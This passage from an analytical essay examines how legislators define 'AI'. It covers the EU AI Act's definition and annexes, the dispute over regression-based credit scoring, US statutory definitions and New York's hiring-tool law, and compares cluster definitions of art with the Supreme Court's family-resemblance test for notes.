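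The most detailed version comes from the German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (8 June 2026). Actuaries calculate risks for insurers, mostly with generalised linear models, a family of formulas that includes logistic regression. These models add up weighted facts and convert the total into a prediction. The paper gives a made-up formula for motor insurance in which each year of a driver's age lowers the sum by 0.025. The prediction is e raised to the power of the sum, so a 20-year-old should make e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as many claims as a 40-year-old with the same car type, region and mileage. Anyone can check that ratio, and it is the same for any two such drivers twenty years apart. The paper compares this with a neural network trained on the same data, whose predictions rise and fall irregularly with age for no obvious reason.

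This is a good argument about risk. It is a less good argument about the definition, which doesn't mention transparency. The German Association of Actuaries goes through the seven elements and finds that its models lack three of them:

- On autonomy, it argues that experts specify the equation and its parameters. But the same paper describes the parameters as statistical estimates from data, and the Commission requires very little autonomy.
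- On adaptiveness, it argues that the models don't change while in use, but the definition doesn't require adaptiveness.
- On inference, it argues that the equation fixes every possible result in advance and that the results are reproducible. That is equally true of a neural network once its weights are fixed.

If these arguments worked, they would also exclude the neural credit scorer from the Act. Regression differs from the scorer in that people can understand it, but excluding it on that ground would require a different rule from the one in Article 3(1). The actuaries also want to exclude cluster analysis, which sorts customers into groups that nobody defined beforehand, although the Commission names clustering as a machine-learning technique.

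Their practical arguments are stronger. If the law imposes the same duties on a transparent formula as on an opaque network, an insurer has less reason to prefer the formula. Financial law already requires banks and insurers to validate and monitor their models, and supervisors who spend time on thirty-year-old methods have less time for new ones. But even if the lender's staff can read a formula, the applicant never sees the weights. A readable formula can also be unfair, for instance if it gives a heavy weight to a postcode where mostly one ethnic group lives.

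### Still unsettled in 2026

If the wide reading were secure, nobody in finance would have needed to ask for anything more. Through 2026 a series of institutions did.

In an opinion of 13 March, the European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked legislators to exclude generalised linear models expressly from the high-risk class when lenders use them for credit scoring. It made an exception for regressions that form part of a more complex AI system, and pointed to paragraph 42 as one place for the clarification. Excluding regression from the high-risk class has a purpose only if regression may be an AI system, so the bank evidently didn't think the guidelines had settled that question.

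The EU's insurance supervisor, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), followed a month later. According to the Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA's call to clarify the application* (2026), EIOPA's letter of 13 April proposed removing generalised linear models, and a related family that can fit curves, from the high-risk class for life and health insurance, provided that people supervise them. MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026) adds that the letter described such models as in use since the 1980s and not autonomous. The Actuarial Association of Europe holds that the guidelines already place these models outside the definition, but still wants legislators to write the principle into the Act.

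German banks and insurers were worried about losing the exclusion. On 23 April the German Banking Industry Committee, writing for about 2,500 companies, reported signs that the Commission's AI Office might reconsider its interpretation and extend the definition to common statistical methods. It also mentioned "interpretative difficulties of some national supervisory authorities". It did not identify the authorities or its evidence, and it had an interest in raising the alarm. At least one national authority, the German financial supervisor BaFin, favours a narrower and more pragmatic definition, according to the German Association of Actuaries.

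The German Banking Industry Committee's paper makes the most useful proposal in the dispute, which is to look at what surrounds the regression. Suppose a neural network turns an applicant's bank statements into a single figure for spending habits, and a regression then uses that figure. A person can read the final formula but can't see how the network produced its most important input. The committee accepts that regression can be part of an AI system in such an arrangement, and wants to exclude only stand-alone models. Its test is vague about updating. The committee treats regular retraining as a sign of a learning system, but it also describes regular review and controlled changes as part of the traditional approach, so a lender that refits its formula every year could fall on either side.

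The regulation of 8 July 2026 amended the Act but left its definition of AI unchanged. Two days later, the insurance supervisor EIOPA wrote to the Commission again about excluding GLMs and GAMs (*Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs*, 2026), which would have been pointless if the amendments had granted the exclusion. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) was also still asking the Commission in July to confirm that its members' standard methods, including mortality tables, fall outside the definition.

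The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, released in May, cover systems that already meet the Act's definition of an AI system. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) welcomes their explanation of credit scoring but finds that banks often have difficulty with the earlier step, because the definition "continues to be a challenge to apply" in finance. A later modification might also bring a previously excluded system under the Act. The Association of German Banks describes the European Banking Authority's efforts to align the Act's requirements with bank supervision, but these efforts affect a credit scoring model only if it is an AI system.

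### The seven test systems

The guidelines change two of the results reached under the definition and Recital 12 alone. The chess program moves from unclear to excluded, and the logistic-regression scorer from AI to disputed.

| System | What the guidelines offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits spreadsheet | Ordinary spreadsheets are basic data processing | Not AI |
| Expert system | Early medical expert systems are AI, but "certain" others are not | Probably AI |
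| Chess program | A minimax chess program is a classical heuristic | Not AI, although search is an AI technique |
| Credit scorer, logistic regression | Paragraph 42, on either reading | Disputed |
| Credit scorer, neural network | Neural networks are machine learning | AI, unless a simple rule performs as well |
| Tax calculator | Basic data processing means rules that humans programmed | Unclear |
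| Chatbot | Models that generate text are AI | AI |

The tax calculator's status remains unclear. An AI model wrote its code, so it doesn't quite fit the Commission's description of fixed, human-programmed rules. As with Recital 12, though, that alone doesn't make it an AI system.

Suppose both credit scorers give the heavily indebted customer a 17% chance of default when she applies for a mortgage, and the bank refuses her. If the bank used the neural network, it has to meet the Act's high-risk duties. If it used the regression and the wide reading of the phrase is correct, it has no duties under the Act, though banking and data protection law still apply. DLA Piper reports that the draft high-risk guidelines count mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not premium credit cards or special loans for things like leisure. The choice of method may therefore make little legal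 difference for a premium card.

A lender that keeps the simpler scoring model to stay outside the Act could explain the refusal to the applicant, but the exclusion in paragraph 42 doesn't depend on whether it does.

### Examples and similar things

The European Commission ends its guidelines by stating that no exhaustive list is possible of the systems that fall inside or outside the definition. It gives the same warning about the examples in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). This closely resembles how Wittgenstein thought people explain games, by describing a few and adding "this and similar things". Weitz adopted that account for art.

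Explaining by example works for games because the listener has played some and already has a rough idea of which similarities count. Officials have no such shared understanding when they classify software. A regression credit scorer resembles the spam filter, because both learned from labelled examples. It also resembles the forecast from last week's average temperature, because both reduce old records to a short calculation. Carroll objected to Weitz that everything resembles everything else in some respect, so somebody has to choose which respects matter. The Commission named method, purpose, age and performance but didn't rank them, and they give different answers for the regression. Its method makes it AI. Its purpose, judging applicants, gives no ground for excluding it, while its age counts towards exclusion. Its performance could count either way, depending on the lender's data and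 on which simple rule someone chooses for the comparison.

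## Listing techniques and listing uses

The examples in the European Commission's guidelines only illustrate a definition, so officials still have to judge which other systems are similar enough to count. Legislators can spare them some of that work by putting a list in the law itself. The list can name techniques, so that a system is covered because of how it works, or uses, so that it is covered because of what it does. The first draft of the AI Act had both kinds of list.

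### Annex I of the 2021 proposal

In April 2021 the Commission proposed to define an AI system as software "developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches" in an annex. The software also had to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people had set. The annex, Annex I, had three entries:

- (a) machine learning of every kind, such as learning from labelled examples or from rewards;
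- (b) approaches that reason from logic or encoded knowledge, as expert systems do;
- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as data come in), and search and optimisation methods.

The Act that legislators finally adopted also has an Annex I, but it lists product safety laws.

A list joined by "or" is still a definition with necessary and sufficient conditions. Writing S for software, Tₐ, T_b and T_c for the three groups of techniques, O for objectives, G for outputs and E for an effect on the environment, the proposal had this form:

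AI ⇔ S ∧ (Tₐ ∨ T_b ∨ T_c) ∧ O ∧ G ∧ E

No single technique is necessary, since an expert system qualifies without any machine learning, but a system must use at least one of the three. That is a valid condition even if the systems it covers have little else in common, just as one can define a Scandinavian as a Dane, a Norwegian or a Swede. Weitz's claim that artworks share no property would not rule out such a definition if somebody could list every kind of art. His argument from novelty is a stronger objection, because a new kind of art would not be on the list.

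When drafters add an entry to such a list with "or", the definition can only get broader, so a long list tends to be over-inclusive and a short one under-inclusive. Conditions they add with "and" can only make the definition narrower.

Critics of Annex I mostly thought it was too long. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, reports the objection that entry (c) would cover virtually any computer program, present or future. The entry listed statistical approaches and search methods, so read literally it would include software that averages a shop's weekly sales or plans a route.

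This did less harm than it seems, because the proposal attached its heavy duties only to uses on another list, Annex III. The shop's averages might have counted as AI, but the shop would have had no duties as a result. Schuett (2019), in a later revision of *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls the proposal's definition of AI an "empty shell" and considers the two annexes the real substance. He complains that people wrongly took the proposal to regulate every use of Bayesian statistics. Trincado Castán raises a stronger concern about a broad definition, that later EU laws were likely to borrow it and might have no Annex III to filter out harmless software.

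Other critics feared that the list was too short, because it named only existing techniques and gave developers a reason to look for unlisted ones. Little evidence so far supports that fear. Today's chatbots hardly existed as products in 2021, but entry (a) easily covers them because they are neural networks trained on data. Broad entries can cover later systems in this way, but their breadth also makes them include too much.

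The Commission also wanted the power to update the list through a delegated act, a binding rule that amends parts of an EU law under powers granted by that law. Parltrack's *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a record of one European parliamentarian's amendments, reproduces part of the article, which would have let the Commission add techniques with characteristics similar to those already listed. Weitz described critics doing much the same when they decide whether a strange new book is a novel. Unlike the critics, who can go on disagreeing, the Commission would have made a decision that bound everyone from a fixed date. It would still have had to decide which similarities mattered, since the proposal didn't specify them.

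### Why legislators dropped the list

The member states wanted to keep ordinary software out of the definition. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a first compromise. This text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), kept the list of techniques but added that a system must work out how to achieve its objectives by learning, reasoning or modelling. It also required the Commission to review every 24 months whether Annexes I and III needed changing.

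The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected to the narrowing in *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope*, citing a real counterpart of the benefits spreadsheet. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates payments with millions of lines of old code in the programming language COBOL. People wrote the rules, so the narrower definition would exclude the system. AlgorithmWatch had earlier reported that the system could automatically create debts that recipients didn't owe.

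A year later the Council put entries (a) and (b) into the definition itself. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) deleted Annex I and removed the Commission's power to amend the definition by delegated act. The Commission could instead specify and update the techniques through implementing acts, which it adopts under closer supervision by the member states.

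Trincado Castán points out that the Council kept the techniques in entry (c) in the draft by moving them into two new recitals, one for each remaining approach. The recital on machine learning listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The recital on logic- and knowledge-based approaches listed expert systems and also search and optimisation methods. Trincado Castán interprets this to mean that the Council wanted to cover statistical methods only when developers use them to build a system of one of the two main kinds.

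The European Parliament's 2023 version of the definition named no techniques. Parliament wanted the definition to align with the work of international organisations, to provide legal certainty and gain wide acceptance. The year before, its Legal Affairs Committee had suggested in a draft opinion a list limited to machine learning and optimisation, which would have left out expert systems. Trincado Castán thinks Parliament's wording was more technologically neutral than a list would have been, but notes the objection that it could still cover conventional software that has been on the market for decades.

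Legislators gave up some certainty when they abandoned the crude list of techniques in Annex I. Under that list, a credit scorer that used logistic regression was plainly AI, because regression is a statistical approach whether or not it counts as learning. The Council's 2022 recital also named logistic regression, but the final Act does not, which left room for banks, insurers and the Commission to dispute whether the guidelines exclude it.

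### Five alternatives or one formula

The United States Congress has used both a list and a single formula. In section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, it listed five things that count as AI:

1. a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience;
2. a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning, communication or physical action, among other abilities;
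3. a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals.

Schuett attributes much of this to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and whether the standard is human or rational. Congress included all four kinds, so its definition mixes techniques, abilities and intentions, and its entries overlap a great deal.

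Some of the entries are very broad. Read literally, the first covers an ordinary thermostat, which works unsupervised in unpredictable weather. The third describes systems that resemble humans but also includes neural networks, so it covers a neural credit scorer not designed to think like a person. The fourth covers methods rather than systems, so logistic regression might count as AI even if no lender ever uses it.

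The list is also open at the end, because Congress wrote that the term AI "includes" these five things. Writing L₁ to L₅ for the entries, the provision establishes only that

(L₁ ∨ L₂ ∨ L₃ ∨ L₄ ∨ L₅) ⇒ AI.

Each entry is sufficient, but a system that meets none of them might still count.

This looseness mattered little at first because section 238 concerned the Defense Department's own research and development, and no company risked a fine for misreading it. Schuett notes that the White House used the same definition in 2020.

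In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, Congress defined AI with the single formula about predictions, recommendations and decisions (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)). The definition uses the word "means", so it covers only systems that fit the formula. A second sentence describes how such systems perceive their environment, turn what they perceive into models and use the models to work out options. A spreadsheet of fixed formulas may well be AI if that sentence only describes typical systems, but probably isn't if the sentence adds a condition.

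A single formula is easier to apply than five, but when it becomes outdated, no other formula covers what it misses. O'Shaughnessy (2022) observed in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* that a definition limited to predictions, recommendations and decisions arguably leaves out systems that generate content. The chatbot among the test systems writes letters, which aren't obviously any of the three. One can argue that the formula still covers the chatbot because a language model predicts the next word, and the European Parliament reasoned similarly in a 2023 recital that treated content as a kind of prediction. Section 238(g) covers the chatbot without this argument because it performs a task requiring human-like communication.

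### The uses in Annex III

The list of uses remained in the AI Act after the negotiations. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. For example, it includes AI systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, unless their purpose is to detect financial fraud.

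Negotiators added and removed uses without changing the headings much. The Council's 2021 compromise added insurance and systems that control pollution. By November 2022, the Council had narrowed the insurance entry to life and health insurance and removed the pollution entry. It had also removed three police or border uses: detecting deepfakes, analysing crime data and checking whether travel documents are genuine. These changes reflect judgements about risk and a good deal of bargaining, and a clearer idea of AI wouldn't have settled them.

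The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act, but only within the eight areas and only if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It could probably add software that screens tenants for private landlords by treating housing as an essential service. Adding a program that chooses which videos teenagers see would probably require a new law, because it fits none of the areas.

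A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3). This exemption began in the Council's 2022 draft as a test of whether a system's output was "purely accessory" to the decision. In the final Act a provider, the company that develops a system or puts its name on it, can claim the exemption if the system poses no significant risk and does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
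- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's judgement.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

There is a good case for exempting a program that copies details from scanned loan applications into a table from the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The case is weaker for a chatbot that summarises each application for a loan officer. Summarising is preparatory work, but a summary that leaves out the applicant's second job may determine the outcome.

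To exclude the most worrying cases, the drafters denied the exemption to any system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as finances or behaviour. Both credit scorers do this, so neither qualifies for the exemption. In other cases, the provider makes the first assessment of its own system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept the duties to document that assessment and to register the system in a public database, but reduced the information that providers must register.

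### Safety components

The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside check before sale. Under the original definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure endangered people or property. Legislators rewrote the definition in 2026 and narrowed the first condition. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.

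Legislators then added a list of excluded functions. An AI system isn't a safety component if it is used only for aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control that have nothing to do with safety. The next paragraph of the Act overrides this list if the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

The exclusions change less than they appear to. Let P mean that a component's purpose is to reduce risks and F that its failure would be dangerous. The definition is then

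safety component ⇔ P ∨ F.

A system that does nothing related to safety already fails P. If it also fails F, it is not a safety component, but if it meets F, the override brings it back within the definition. For example, software that sends empty lift cabins to the busiest floors is outside the definition with or without the list, unless a fault in it could move a cabin while someone is stepping in.

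There may be one exception, because the definition covers danger to persons "or property" but the override covers only health and safety. Suppose a program saves gas by changing when a boiler runs, and a fault in it could let the pipes freeze and flood an empty house. The exclusion seems to apply to this program, and the override may not reverse that.

For everything else, the list is mainly useful as reassurance. Under the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance won't automatically bring high-risk duties. A lift manufacturer no longer has to work this out from the definition, which is some help even if the answer was always the same. Parliament adopted the whole package of amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

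### Spreadsheets and calculators by name

American drafters have used similar lists to exclude ordinary software, partly because of an argument in New York. In 2017 the City Council set up a task force on the city's use of automated decision systems. According to O'Shaughnessy, a city agency objected at a hearing that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. The members could not agree on the scope, and by the end of its eighteen-month term the task force had narrowed its aim from examining how the city used such systems to defining which ones needed oversight.

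The council addressed the objection when it regulated hiring software. Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of any "automated employment decision tool", publish a summary and notify candidates. The law excludes tools that neither support discretionary decisions nor materially affect people, such as junk-mail filters, calculators, spreadsheets and databases.

California's privacy regulator did much the same in its final rules on automated decision-making technology, which took effect in January 2026. The rules exclude calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and several other kinds of software, provided that these "do not replace human decisionmaking". The state's 2025 rules on employment discrimination contain a similar list and condition. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, also excluded calculators and spreadsheets from its high-risk class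 unless the software made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to give them a job or a loan. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before any of it had applied.

These exclusions have the same structure as the one for safety components. The California rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, and they exclude a spreadsheet only if it doesn't do that. A California lender that lets a spreadsheet refuse loans, with nobody reviewing the results, can't rely on the exclusion. The Commission's guidelines treat ordinary spreadsheets as basic data processing because of how they work, regardless of what decisions they are used to make. A condition on use makes the named exclusion nearly redundant, but an exclusion without one can exempt software that does real harm.

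### What employers did in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 combines a list of techniques with one use. To be covered, a tool must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and it must "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion in hiring or promotion. The techniques are so broad that coverage depends almost entirely on the second requirement, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

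The city began to enforce the law two years after the council passed it. To check compliance, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators examine 391 employers as a job applicant would. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, and an employer that did could decide that the score didn't influence its decisions enough for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues coined "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is not covered by the law or is ignoring it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law hadn't defined its key terms clearly enough. In practice, auditors,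 software vendors and employers were deciding what counted as a covered tool.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Weak enforcement explains part of this gap, so the definition isn't responsible for all of it. But such different totals under the same law are some evidence against the idea that uses are easy to identify.

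### The case for dropping the word

Schuett argues that legislators should stop using "AI" to set the scope of a law. He derives six requirements for a legal definition from European and American legal principles and from good drafting practice. A definition should not be over-inclusive, which would breach proportionality, or under-inclusive, which would make the law ineffective. It should be precise and understandable, so that people can know their obligations. It should also be practicable, so that it can be applied with little effort and ordinary information, and flexible enough to survive technical change.

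He then compares existing definitions of AI with three alternatives based on a system's technique, its use or its capabilities, such as the ability to act physically on its surroundings.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technique | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
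| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett admits that the scores are subjective. He recommends starting from the risk that a law aims to reduce and combining elements, as in a law that covers facial recognition based on supervised learning and used for police purposes. He answers the objection that courts cope with vague words all the time by arguing that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is very vague. Courts would face the same problem if the definition were left to them.

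His case against "AI" is strong, but he is too generous to the alternatives. The argument over logistic regression suggests that determining which technique a system uses is not as easy as he thinks, and the same problem arises in his own proposals. He wants the Commission to distinguish a recruiting system based on "a simple statistical approach" from one based on supervised learning, which he defines as learning a function from labelled examples. A logistic regression fitted to past applicants marked "hired" or "rejected" belongs in both categories.

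Combining elements also has a drawback that his table doesn't show. Each alternative misses some cases, and a definition that joins them with "and" misses more. Under his example, police could buy a facial recognition system trained by some other method and the law would not apply, although the people it misidentified would be no better off.

Others would remove both the term "AI" and any reference to technique. Paul Waller, of the University of Bradford, argues that regulators should concentrate on actions that may harm people in a particular field, such as medicine or policing, whatever the technology. The British exam results of 2020 support his argument. When school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, officials used an algorithm to derive grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. O'Shaughnessy points out that the algorithm used statistical methods that were decades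 old, yet raised the same concerns about bias and transparency as much more complex systems. A law limited to modern machine learning would not have covered it.

There are two good arguments against a law covering every automated decision. First, it would burden many small companies that write conventional software. Trincado Castán reports that even the lowest estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act are around €5,000, though researchers dispute their precision. Second, some of the Act's duties address problems typical of AI. In its 2026 amendments, the European Union names bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, some of which hardly arise in software that only applies fixed formulas.

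The second reply, however, is a reason to vary duties by technique, and it doesn't require the law to use technique to decide which systems it covers. The Act already varies one duty this way in Article 10, which sets quality standards for the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. If the developers didn't train a model on data, the standards apply only to the test data. Legislators could do the same for other duties, with a system's use determining whether the law applies and its technique determining which duties make sense.

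### The seven test systems

The table applies Annex I of the 2021 proposal as a list of techniques and the current Annex III as a list of uses. It assumes that the system does not first have to qualify as AI.

| System | Techniques in the 2021 Annex I | Uses in Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits spreadsheet | Probably not listed | Listed if it decides who is eligible |
| Expert system | Listed | Not listed for ordinary diagnosis |
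| Chess program | Listed, as a search method | Not listed |
| Credit scorer, logistic regression | Listed | Listed |
| Credit scorer, neural network | Listed | Listed |
| Tax calculator | Listed if "developed with" covers AI-written code | Not listed |
| Chatbot | Listed | Depends on its purpose |

The two lists give the same result for the credit scorers but different results for the spreadsheet and the chess program. If the aim is to protect people from bad decisions, the list of uses gives the better result for those two. The gap left by the expert system is smaller than it looks, because the Act can also cover it through the rules on medical devices.

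The tax calculator shows a weakness in Annex I that had little practical effect in 2021. The Commission's proposal covered software "developed with" a listed technique, and the drafters surely meant software that contains a learned model or something comparable. But a programmer who has an AI model write a calculator has literally developed it with machine learning. As with the words "defined solely" in Recital 12, the spread of AI coding would have brought more and more ordinary software under the definition without any amendment.

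The chatbot is the hardest case for a list of uses. The Council's 2021 compromise stated that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose, and that selling or using one would therefore trigger none of the Act's requirements. A year later the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to such systems, and the final Act has separate rules for the models they are built on. Annex III still applies to a chatbot once it is used for a listed purpose.

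If a small firm starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it may become the provider of a high-risk system. Normally the original developer must then cooperate and hand over technical documentation. Under the 2026 text, the developer doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The firm would then have a provider's duties for a model it didn't build and can't inspect.

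## Family-resemblance tests: counting and weighing features

A system meets Article 3(1) only if it has every required element, whereas a list of techniques or uses covers any system that matches one entry. Legislators could choose an option in between by listing several features typical of AI and covering any system that has enough of them, without requiring any particular one. Philosophers have studied how such a cluster test works for art, and American judges have applied a similar test to financial investments since 1990.

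### Ten criteria for art

Weitz's "criteria of recognition" were a loose set of features, most of which an artwork usually has. Gaut (2000), in *'Art' as a Cluster Concept*, made the idea more exact by stating how such features combine. Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, quote the ten criteria he used in a later article. In plainer words, they are:

1. It is beautiful, or has a related aesthetic quality.
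2. It expresses emotion.
3. It is intellectually challenging.
4. Its form is complex and coherent.
5. It can convey complex meanings.
6. It shows an individual point of view.
7. It is an exercise of creative imagination.
8. Making or performing it took a lot of skill.
9. It belongs to an established art form.
10. Its maker intended to make a work of art.

On Gaut's account, anything that meets all ten criteria is art, anything that meets none is not, and many things that meet only some are art. He argues case by case that no single criterion is necessary. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* isn't beautiful, Aesop's fables don't convey complex meanings, and the first works in a new art form can't belong to an established one. Ancient Egyptian art fails at least three criteria, because it shows no concern for individuality, isn't intellectually challenging and didn't come from an intention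 to make art. Gaut still counts it as art because it meets six others.

He allows one exception. An artwork has to be the product of an action, so Weitz's driftwood is not art, however lovely it is.

The philosopher Fokt points out that two artworks can therefore qualify without sharing a single criterion. Fokt also remarks that there is no great theory behind the choice of the ten, which are properties that people ordinarily count in favour of calling something art. If someone found an obvious artwork that met none of them, Gaut would add an eleventh, because he is mainly defending the form of the account and not the particular criteria. This makes the account hard to refute. Legislators can't add criteria so freely, since they can't amend a statute every time someone thinks of a counterexample.

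### An "or" of "ands"

Gaut concluded that nobody can define "art", because no criterion on his list is necessary. He repeated this in *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (2005), a reply to three critics. One of them, Stephen Davies, had suggested that a cluster account is really a definition made up of alternatives joined by "or".

A small case shows why. Take five features, A to E, and suppose that a thing falls under a concept if it has at least two of them. Five features make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, so one can write the test out in full:

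(A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (A ∧ D) ∨ (A ∧ E) ∨ (B ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ D) ∨ (B ∧ E) ∨ (C ∧ D) ∨ (C ∧ E) ∨ (D ∧ E)

Anything with at least two of the features has both features in at least one bracket, so it satisfies the long formula. Anything that satisfies the formula has both features in some bracket, so it has at least two. The count and the formula therefore cover exactly the same things. No single feature is necessary, since a thing without A, for example, can still qualify by having B and C.

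One can even rewrite the test as a list of conditions that must all hold. A thing has at least two of the five features exactly when it doesn't lack any four of them. So it must have at least one feature from every group of four:

(A ∨ B ∨ C ∨ D) ∧ (A ∨ B ∨ C ∨ E) ∧ (A ∨ B ∨ D ∨ E) ∧ (A ∨ C ∨ D ∨ E) ∧ (B ∨ C ∨ D ∨ E)

Each bracket is a necessary condition, and the five together are sufficient, so this is a closed concept in Weitz's sense. Weighting the features doesn't change that. Five yes-or-no features have only 32 possible combinations, and any fixed weighting rule classifies each one as covered or not covered, so a drafter could list them all on one page.

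Longworth and Scarantino accept the objection but qualify it. Gaut's conditions, as he stated them, are too weak to be equivalent to a definition of this kind, because they also admit irrelevant features. The philosopher Aaron Meskin gave the example of "made on a Thursday". If this is added to the ten criteria, Gaut's conditions still hold. All eleven features together are enough for art, some smaller sets are enough, no one feature is necessary, and every artwork has at least one of them. Being made on a Thursday would then "count toward" being art. Longworth and Scarantino repair this by admitting a feature only if it belongs to some sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient without it. Being made on a Thursday fails this test, because removing it from a sufficient set never makes the set insufficient.

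Their repair works for art because people already have a fair idea of which things are art. Legislators stipulate what counts, so they have nothing comparable to check a definition against. If a statute listed six features, including "released on a Thursday", and required two of them, the release day would affect which systems the law covered. The only objection would be that the release day has nothing to do with the law's purpose. Drafters therefore have to justify every feature by that purpose, including ones that seem typical of AI, such as running on expensive chips.

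The dispute is partly about the word "definition". Gaut uses it only for a set of features that are each necessary and together sufficient, while Longworth and Scarantino also use it for a list of alternative sets, each sufficient by itself. Hazelwood (2021), in *Practice-centered pluralism and a disjunctive theory of art*, goes further and combines existing theories of art into one disjunctive definition, by analogy with biology, which has several concepts of a species. Magnus and Mag Uidhir, in *Art concept pluralism undermines the definitional project*, like the analogy but reply that basing such a definition on it is a mistake. Legislators don't need to settle this dispute, since they aren't trying to discover what AI really is.

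A cluster test with fixed features and a fixed pass mark is no more open than Article 3(1). Longworth and Scarantino note that joining precise concepts with "or" gives a precise result. Like Gaut, they leave some doubt about which sets of features are enough, and that doubt keeps the concept's boundary blurred. A legal test stays open in a similar way if judges may choose the weights in each case or add features to the list, and American courts do both.

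### When a note is a security

A note is a written promise to repay a debt. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, one of the main American laws on trading investments, includes "any note" in its definition of a security. Read literally, the definition would make the paper someone signs to buy a car on credit a security, like a share or a bond.

The question reached the Supreme Court after a farmers' cooperative in Arkansas and Oklahoma went bankrupt in 1984. The cooperative had raised money by selling notes that holders could cash in on demand. It kept the interest rate above what local banks paid and advertised the notes as an "Investment Program". More than 1,600 people held notes worth $10 million in total. They sued the cooperative's auditors for fraud, and their claim depended on whether the notes were securities.

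Some lower courts had required a note to meet all four conditions of a test to count as a security. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1990), Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected that test because judges had designed it for a different item in the statute. He adopted a "family resemblance" test from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

Under this test, a court presumes that a note is a security. A party can rebut the presumption by showing that the note strongly resembles a kind of note on a list of exceptions that judges have built up. The list covered notes for consumer credit, home mortgages, short-term loans secured on a small business, "character" loans to bank customers, and bank loans for a company's current operations. It also covered short-term notes secured on money that customers owe the borrower, and notes that put an ordinary trade debt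 in writing.

Marshall thought the list was not enough by itself, because nobody can judge whether a new note resembles these without knowing "what it is about those instruments" that takes them out of the class. Carroll's complaint against Weitz is much the same. Marshall answered it by naming four factors:

- **Motives.** A seller who wants general funds for a business and a buyer who wants a profit suggest a security. Buying a consumer good or covering a temporary shortage of cash suggests the opposite.
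- **Distribution.** Selling to a broad segment of the public suggests a security.
- **Public expectations.** A note may be a security because the investing public reasonably thinks it is one.
- **Other protection.** Something else, such as another set of regulations, may reduce the risk so much that securities law is unnecessary.

If a note isn't similar enough to anything on the list, the court uses the same four factors to decide whether to add a new kind of note. This is close to the procedure that Weitz described for the novel. Unlike Weitz, Marshall specified both the starting examples and the respects in which a new case has to resemble them. He also reversed the effect of resemblance, so that a note similar to the examples falls outside the law.

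The cooperative's notes were an easy case because all four factors favoured treating them as securities. Marshall acknowledged that under this test people may not know whether a note is a security when they issue it. He thought the flexibility was worth that uncertainty, because sellers could design instruments to fall outside a more exact definition. If Congress had valued flexibility too highly, he wrote, it was up to Congress to correct that.

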